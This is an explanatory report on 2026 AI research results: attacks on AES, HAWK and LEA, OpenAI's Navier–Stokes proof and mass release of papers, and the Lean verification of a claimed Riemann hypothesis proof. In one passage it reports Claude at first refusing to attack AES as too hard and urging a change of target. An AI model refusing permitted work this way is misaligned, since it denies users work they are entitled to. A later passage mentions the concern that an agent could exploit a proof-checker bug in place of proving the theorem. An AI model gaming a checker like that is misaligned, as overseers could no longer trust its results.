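The attack on reduced AES is useful only for measuring AES's safety margin. The baseline is a 2013 attack by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, which needs the same number of messages, 2^105, and 2^99 units of computing time. Nasr and Carlini put the new attack's time at 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 units, depending on how one measures it. Anthropic's statement that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster comes from this comparison.

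Ivezic points out that the gain is much smaller by the usual measure, which is the largest of an attack's requirements. The faster attack still needs 2^105 messages, so by that measure it is no improvement. Nasr and Carlini say this too, and they offer a second version that gives up some of the time saved to use fewer messages. By the same measure, it requires 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack. That is an improvement of about six and a half times, or about four times if one of their assumptions is wrong. Both the 800 and the 4 are fair figures, but a reader who sees only the first will overestimate how much the attack on AES has improved.

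Nobody can confirm any of these figures by recovering a key. Anthropic released code that runs the complete attack on a miniature cipher resembling AES, but its 24-bit key has fewer than 17 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can try almost instantly. The miniature run therefore shows that the steps fit together but doesn't test the claimed speed. For real 7-round AES, the code measures individual parts of the attack, and Nasr and Carlini calculate the total from those measurements. They had parts of the attack programmed separately in three languages, which guards against coding mistakes but not against a mistake in the reasoning that connects the parts.

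Claude found the main idea in about three days and refined it within the week. Nasr and Carlini then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month checking the reasoning before they were confident that the method was correct. Anthropic notes that the two are not experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker and might have caught things they missed. Anthropic also says it consulted academics about both results.

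The cryptographer Matthew Green assessed both results in Cryptography Engineering (2026) the day after they came out. He called the HAWK result "very meaningful" and easy to verify, because Anthropic can send anyone the code. He described the AES result as a modest improvement on paper and doubted whether the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail. Green did not report an error, and he does not specialise in this area. His doubt applies to most attacks of this type, including the 2013 one, which nobody has run either.

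Anthropic also mentioned attacks it hadn't yet written up, including one on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needs 2^98 pairs of messages, while Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is more confident in this attack than in the AES one because its staff can pick a random key and watch the program recover it. Outsiders couldn't run that test in July because Anthropic had released neither a paper nor the program. Once the program is available, the LEA attack should be easier to check than the AES one.

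### How much Claude did on its own

Anthropic says Claude achieved both results mostly autonomously, and that each cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers. Its evidence for this is more detailed for the AES result, where it published the researcher's messages with the typing mistakes left in.

At first Claude would not try to attack AES, which it called "just genuinely hard", and suggested a different target. The researcher answered that models tend to give up on problems they believe impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own agents and found some ideas for attacking 6-round AES. The researcher asked "why not do aes-128 r7?" and sent three more substantive messages over the next three days, first telling Claude to look for new attacks, then refusing a change of target, and finally asking it to avoid "low hanging fruit".

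None of these messages contains any mathematics, but they do contain judgement about which problem was worth solving and when to ignore the model's advice to stop. Without that judgement there would have been no result. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) divides the credit sensibly. It credits Claude with the central idea, the optimisations and the arguments for correctness, and notes that Claude didn't decide to study AES or to publish.

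Anthropic describes the human help with HAWK but does not publish the messages. The operator knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices, and mostly advised Claude on keeping track of ideas and choosing software libraries. Several copies of Claude worked together for about 60 hours. One rejected the decisive idea as unworkable before another made it work. The paper's claims are slightly more cautious than those in the company's summary. It calls most of the discoveries "AI-assisted" and says that its human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work.

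Claude also built on earlier work. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry could halve HAWK's security. Claude found a way to get such a symmetry from a public key, which they had not known how to do. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers, and Saarinen remarks that the HAWK team knew most of the attack's ingredients well. Green likewise saw no fundamentally new mathematics in it, only a more thorough use of known tools. The result is therefore less original than the headlines implied. Green is worried that known tools were enough, because many other systems rest on problems that few people have examined so patiently.

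The published record supports Anthropic's account but can't fully confirm it. The transcript that Anthropic (2026) released for AES covers one session, in which Claude's task was to invent a new kind of attack on 6 rounds. Claude rewrote the transcript afterwards, keeping every action but summarising the programs it ran and the output it saw. Anthropic also doesn't say how many other ciphers it tried without success. $100,000 is a fair estimate of what the next such result will cost if HAWK and AES were two targets out of three, but it is much too low if they were two out of fifty.

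## OpenAI's proofs of 2026: credit and the load on reviewers

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof either way since 2000. Few people doubted the theorem, because a Lean proof came with the written one, but they argued about whose ideas the proof used and whether OpenAI had benefited from another team's work.

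### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than made of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a singularity or a blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up is a failure of the equations to describe real fluids. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, counteracts blow-up by smoothing the motion.

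The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that the equations never break down, and C and D state that they sometimes do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. In that proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The force has to be smooth because otherwise pushing infinitely hard would be enough to produce infinite speed.

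This fully meets the prize's wording, although OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. It leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. An AI-assisted attempt at that question appeared on 20 November. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Terence Tao described the attempt as readable but incomplete.

### Two teams and a rumour

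Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced solutions to several related problems about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. One of these problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The pair had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's, and by 22 August they had a proof for the Euler problem that had been checked in Lean.

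Both teams relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The two AI-assisted teams seem to have made the method work with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also names Fan Zheng and points out that OpenAI's paper cites all three.

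OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and then set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents (copies of the model working together) found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, where a group of about 10,000 finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

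OpenAI and Buckmaster describe their contacts differently. OpenAI says that it approached Buckmaster and Alpöge on 6 September, after the Lean check was complete, because it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It says it offered them a simultaneous release, recognition of their priority and a look at its prompts. Buckmaster says that he had already told a mathematician at OpenAI in writing on 3 September that he and Alpöge would soon post work in this area. According to Scientific American, he alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that the pair had used a particular method on a related problem, and OpenAI denied it.

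The more serious question is whether OpenAI's staff or agents had access to what the pair had typed into its products. Buckmaster says he doesn't know. OpenAI says that no person or agent there saw any of the work before its release. It also says that "de-identified data derived from their usage" is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

The similarity between the two teams' routes is weak evidence of a leak, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI also says it gave the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, so it would have tried C and D without a tip. But the rumour did help, since OpenAI says it prompted the whole effort. Someone who believes a problem has just been solved has a much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

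### Claims that a Lean proof can't settle

Different claims about the result need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | a Lean proof, plus a reading of the formal statement | the Lean files |
| The written proof is right | specialists who have read all of it | the paper |
| The agents supplied the mathematics | every prompt and the agents' messages | OpenAI's summary |
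| OpenAI did not use the other team's work | dated prompts, and records of what the agents read and what the model trained on | OpenAI's word |
| One team was first | dated drafts and Lean files | dates given by each side |

The second row may be surprising, since OpenAI described its Lean files as formalisations of the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why a Lean check doesn't cover the written argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result.

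Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives (successive rates of change) of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere the Lean code establishes a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the theorem doesn't depend on whether the paper's bounds are correct, because the Lean proof uses its own. But anyone who wants to reuse the paper's lemma has to check it by hand.

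Lean files are more useful for settling who was first. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, observes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. The date on a private file can't be trusted, but its owner can publish a hash of it, as entrants to First Proof could, to show that the file existed by that date. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had done this on 22 August, they could have proved their date without revealing the method. Their priority for Euler is not in dispute, because OpenAI concedes it for the version with an outside force, the only version they had solved.

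Autonomy is the hardest claim to check. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that its model had received only the problem statement. The company's account, published two days later, describes much more direction. Staff chose the problems, moved agents between them, and gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the agents did the mathematics while people managed the search, which is still extraordinary. But this is hard to check because outsiders have only a few paragraphs about the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes.

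### 722 papers in one day

On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, and on 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 problems (377 in later reports). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release within four days. Problem counts marked "about" below are calculated from their percentages.

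| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 (63%) |
| Special cases solved | about 100 (27%) |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 (42%) |
| Results with the prompt and a summary of the reasoning | 10 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

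OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the number of attempts, which it had left out of its unit distance announcement in May. The model got a result on about 9% of the problems it tried, compared with 0.6% for Aletheia on the Erdős problems ten months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the problems were different and OpenAI's total of 372 results could still shrink, as Aletheia's did.

OpenAI's October results came with weaker evidence than its summer results. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten results it published on 1 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of these "could have issues", as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers on Fortnow's website.

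OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Such chains are more likely in a release of this size, because the papers build on each other before anyone outside has read them. One of the biggest results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

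OpenAI told reporters that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If both statements are right, the October results are better evidence of autonomy than the Navier–Stokes result, because a single prompt leaves little room for steering. But outsiders can read the prompt for only ten of the results, and the ten "reasoning traces" are summaries of the model's work rather than records of it.

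The three-hour figure also doesn't apply to every result. One of the papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the primes are spread, never have a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the relevant zeros all have real part exactly 1/2, but before October mathematicians had only been able to rule out zeros in a narrowing region next to real part 1. The new result was among the best checked, with a Lean statement only nine lines long and an outside replication. But by OpenAI's account it did not come from the standard procedure, so people are wrong to cite it as an example of what one prompt can do.

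Including the failures also raises the cost per success. Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that three hours of this computing costs between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts used about as much, each result cost nearly 11 times that, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a problem on which specialists have spent years.

### The Unique Games proof

One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about long lists of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because a guess for one unknown determines the unknowns that share an equation with it, and so on. Khot conjectured that if only 99% of the equations can hold at once and the clock has enough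 hours, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Computer scientists cared about the conjecture because it would limit how close to the best answer they can efficiently get for many other problems. One is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

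Rumours of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture spread before OpenAI published one. On 11 September, Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, began to receive messages suggesting that he publish anything he had. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own. They had to decide whether to publish without knowing if a proof existed, since OpenAI did not release it for another three and a half weeks.

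The Unique Games paper came with a Lean proof. The most detailed early assessment of the paper is by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, includes text messages she sent him on the night of the release. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and said that its citations were often irrelevant and that it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known obstacles. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what a central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

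Moshkovitz also thought the mathematics was new. The proof uses a strange recursive code, unlike those researchers in the area normally use, and the paper proves the limits for the main applications directly, without going through the conjecture. She still suspected that a more natural proof exists. These were first impressions from a single evening, but the complaints about the writing are compatible with the praise for the construction, since Lean guarantees that the argument holds but someone still has to work out why.

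That work had barely begun when the papers appeared. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Torres, Kevin Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the standard audit tools on many of the Lean proofs. By early December, nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 722 papers anyone had read in full.

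### New rules for authors

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limits each author to five submissions, posts them publicly under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences.

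The limit evidently did not keep the total down. The video may help more, because a reviewer can watch it in minutes and often tell whether the speaker understands the argument. It is not a strong test, since an author can read out a script that a model wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but 1,665 interviews would add to the burden the rules are meant to reduce.

Mathematicians disagree about who should sign a proof that a machine found. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves credit for people. OpenAI signed the Navier–Stokes paper as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI system can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally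 responsible for mistakes. This is a good reason not to list Claude as an author, and also not to list a company if nobody there can answer questions about the proof.

Disclosure is easier to agree on. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. His essay opens with such a statement, listing the tasks he gave GPT-5.6 Sol, including reminding him of words he could define but not recall. If OpenAI had written a similar statement and readers had trusted it, it would have answered some of the questions about Navier–Stokes on the first day.

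In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement rather than replace existing practice, and that universities change what they reward. The participants concede that many of their proposals would give academics more work, at least for a while.

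### The dispute over rapid release

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI's response to the statement led to the creation of an advisory group. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an external board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an independent group of nine unpaid members. The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems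 on models that other researchers can't use, then gives advice for companies that carry on anyway. It bases this advice on a long-standing norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

OpenAI published the October papers a week later and said that it had drawn on this advice. Its two main reasons for releasing results quickly are that the world should know how fast AI is improving and that other people can build on the mathematics, which the company has promised to pay for workshops to study. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues similarly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working, and that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries. The scramble over Unique Games is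 another argument for speed, since a company that withholds a proof leaves other people working on a problem that is no longer open.

The main objection is that OpenAI saves time by publishing rough papers and leaves the checking to referees and people like Moshkovitz, who are usually unpaid for it. If a specialist needed two weeks to read each of the 722 papers properly, reading them all would take nearly 28 years of full-time work, while the model needed about three hours of computing for an average result. The few people able to read such a paper are also the ones whose own research it has just overtaken.

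The arguments for speed are good reasons to announce a solution and publish its proof promptly, but they don't require releasing hundreds of results before they are ready. OpenAI could have started with the 156 or so that had complete Lean proofs and published the rest as their formal versions were finished. Its own system had needed only 17 hours to formalise Navier–Stokes. Formalising each proof first would probably have caught the sign error before publication, and readers could have spent their time understanding the proofs instead of looking for mistakes.

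## The Riemann hypothesis: checking 17 million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The note linked to the formal proof, an archive of Lean code. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

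Reading the code at one line per second, without a break, would take more than six months. The people who maintain Lean and its library Mathlib nevertheless announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. It does so at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

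### The first day

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Most of the times below come from that log.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | All 175,187 files finish compiling on Sutherland's machine, with no errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel finishes rechecking every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda, a checker written separately from Lean's kernel, accepts the whole proof |
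| 21:19 | con-leche, a checker that comes with its own correctness proof, accepts the whole proof and confirms that the five main theorems match the agreed statements |
| about 21:55 | The checker lean4lean accepts the last of the files |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |

The certification came about 21 hours after Sutherland's machine finished compiling the code. By then dozens of other people had compiled it too, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their builds matter because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a sceptic might not want Claude to help check Claude's proof. The other builds produced the same export, a file containing the raw proof, and Sutherland published the commands for checking it. Anyone with a 64-thread machine and about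 50 GB of memory can check the export with con-leche in under four minutes.

The communities organised their statement around four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier for readers of OpenAI's October papers.

### The statement

Buzzard's first question is whether the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. But a successful proof doesn't expose a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove, like the condition missing from Erdős's problem 124.

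Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition, and Alpöge's theorem used it unchanged. Readers therefore had to check only this short statement and the definition of the zeta function, and Alpöge and Claude could not choose a more convenient wording.

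Other famous problems don't have this advantage. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

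A practical test also supports Mathlib's definition. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's definition had been trivially true by mistake, the existing proof would have amounted to a proof of Robin's inequality on its own, which is hardly believable.

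Alpöge's archive contains four further theorems, including the generalised hypothesis, which is the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how the primes divide between those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. The generalised statement needed more reading because the trivial zeros lie in different places depending on the function, so it has to handle more cases. The joint certification covers only the original hypothesis, but Sutherland's comparison covers all five theorems. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) describes the generalised statement as previously vetted too. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to an explanation of why each of the five theorems is stated correctly.

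A headline announcing the "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can mislead, because some mathematicians use that name for much broader families of functions, and Alpöge's theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions.

### Compiling the code

The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. Outsiders can find this difficult to confirm. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. Compiling a stranger's code is also risky because the code can in theory delete the user's files, so Buzzard compiled it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine.

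Everyone who reported trying to compile Alpöge's archive succeeded. Maier adds that a second build inside a sandbox produced the same export as the first, so the code had not behaved differently when it had access to the whole computer.

Compiling is weak evidence on its own, because Lean accepts a file with only a warning when an author has written "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. Authors use "sorry" to sketch an argument before filling in the details, and a person could easily overlook one in an archive of 175,187 files.

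### Matching the proof to the statement

Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the theorem it appears to prove. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files to show how code can fail this test. All seven compile, but five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number.

Three of the files use altered definitions. If an author redefines the symbol 5 to mean 4, then "2 + 2 = 5" is true in the new sense and every kernel will accept it. Only a person reading the definitions would notice. Two files rely on an extra axiom or an unfinished step, which a user can find by having Lean list everything a theorem assumes. One file bypasses the kernel, which a user can detect by running the compiled result through a kernel.

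The people who checked the Riemann proof looked for each of these. Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 supporting files with the official copies and found every byte identical, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. His list of assumptions for the five theorems contained only Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all of Mathlib uses. An unfinished step anywhere in the argument would have appeared on that list. Lean's kernel also rechecked every compiled file.

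Volunteers then wrote a challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean users had asked for in their 2025 debate about claimed proofs of open problems. Two tools, Comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches the statement in that file.

OpenAI's October release shows why this step matters. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

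### Bugs in the checking software

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. This was a practical concern in 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof.

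de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of nested definition, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement at all follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Comparator would not have helped without a second kernel, since Lean's release notes say that the bug could be exploited through it.

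nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug elsewhere, and the disproof exploited both. Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a discouraging conclusion in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI system specialised in security, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although researchers went looking for those mistakes and nobody had used them in a claimed proof.

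Other bugs did less damage. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in July, but it could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's release notes say that Comparator was not affected. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presented a fake proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The fault was in the code that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's archive uses. This is another reason not to rely on Lean's ordinary display of a successful check.

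Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, spent the summer on a more thorough remedy, a checker called con-leche with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls the worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to prove a hard theorem. He had never seen an agent do this without being asked, but he thought Lean needed such a checker. Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under his supervision, and Lean began shipping it in October (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

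| Checker | Origin | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Had the bugs found in July |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | Had its own bug in July |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | Copied the kernel's handling of the definitions behind the Collatz bug |
| con-leche | Claude and Breitner, in Lean | Could still fail through a bug in Lean's compiler |
| con-ron | An AI translation of con-leche into Rust | Uses the same method as con-leche |

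All five checkers accepted the Riemann proof, but they are not fully independent. con-ron follows con-leche's method, and lean4lean copies part of Lean's kernel. Relying on con-leche is also somewhat circular, because Lean's kernel checked its correctness proof. That proof also assumes that ordinary set theory contains no contradictions. Even so, a false Riemann proof would have had to exploit separate flaws in Lean's kernel, in nanoda, and in con-leche or the compiler behind it, all without anyone noticing. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems fair.

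Some of the runs looked like failures at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean returned "declined" because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. lean4lean hit its limit on computing steps in five files and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Someone who saw only "declined" or "timeout" could have wrongly reported that a checker had rejected the proof.

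The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reports that the kernel's run on the export had not finished by the morning of 22 November, a day after the statement. The discrepancy was small because the kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one at a time. Buzzard was still waiting for Comparator to complete its full run.

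A shorter proof soon made that wait matter much less. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. It was less than half a per cent of the original length and had identical theorem statements. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran Comparator on it in its strictest mode. After five hours, all five checkers and a hardened variant of Lean's kernel had accepted the proof. His computing cluster did not allow a sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

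### A 940-page draft on the same day

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, a young mathematician at Stanford, had written the 940-page draft without AI. Torres reports that Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

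The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months and said it was "undergoing major revision". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. It would therefore be unfair to treat the draft as a failed proof. Masullo had also not chosen to publish it, and some of the problems may be repairable, as the first error in Chen's lattice paper was.

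The two cases still show how differently outsiders can judge correctness. An expert had spent months on Masullo's draft without deciding whether it was correct, and the AI-assisted readers produced reports that somebody then had to check. Readers of Alpöge's archive had a verdict in a day but could say very little about its ideas. Masullo's draft explains its reasoning, which other people can criticise and perhaps use even if the main argument fails.

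### DeMillo's objection

Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks mathematicians don't accept a theorem because of a verdict of this kind. In 1979 he, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applied this argument to OpenAI's October papers two days before Alpöge's announcement. They argue that someone still has to check the definitions and the checking software, and that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct.

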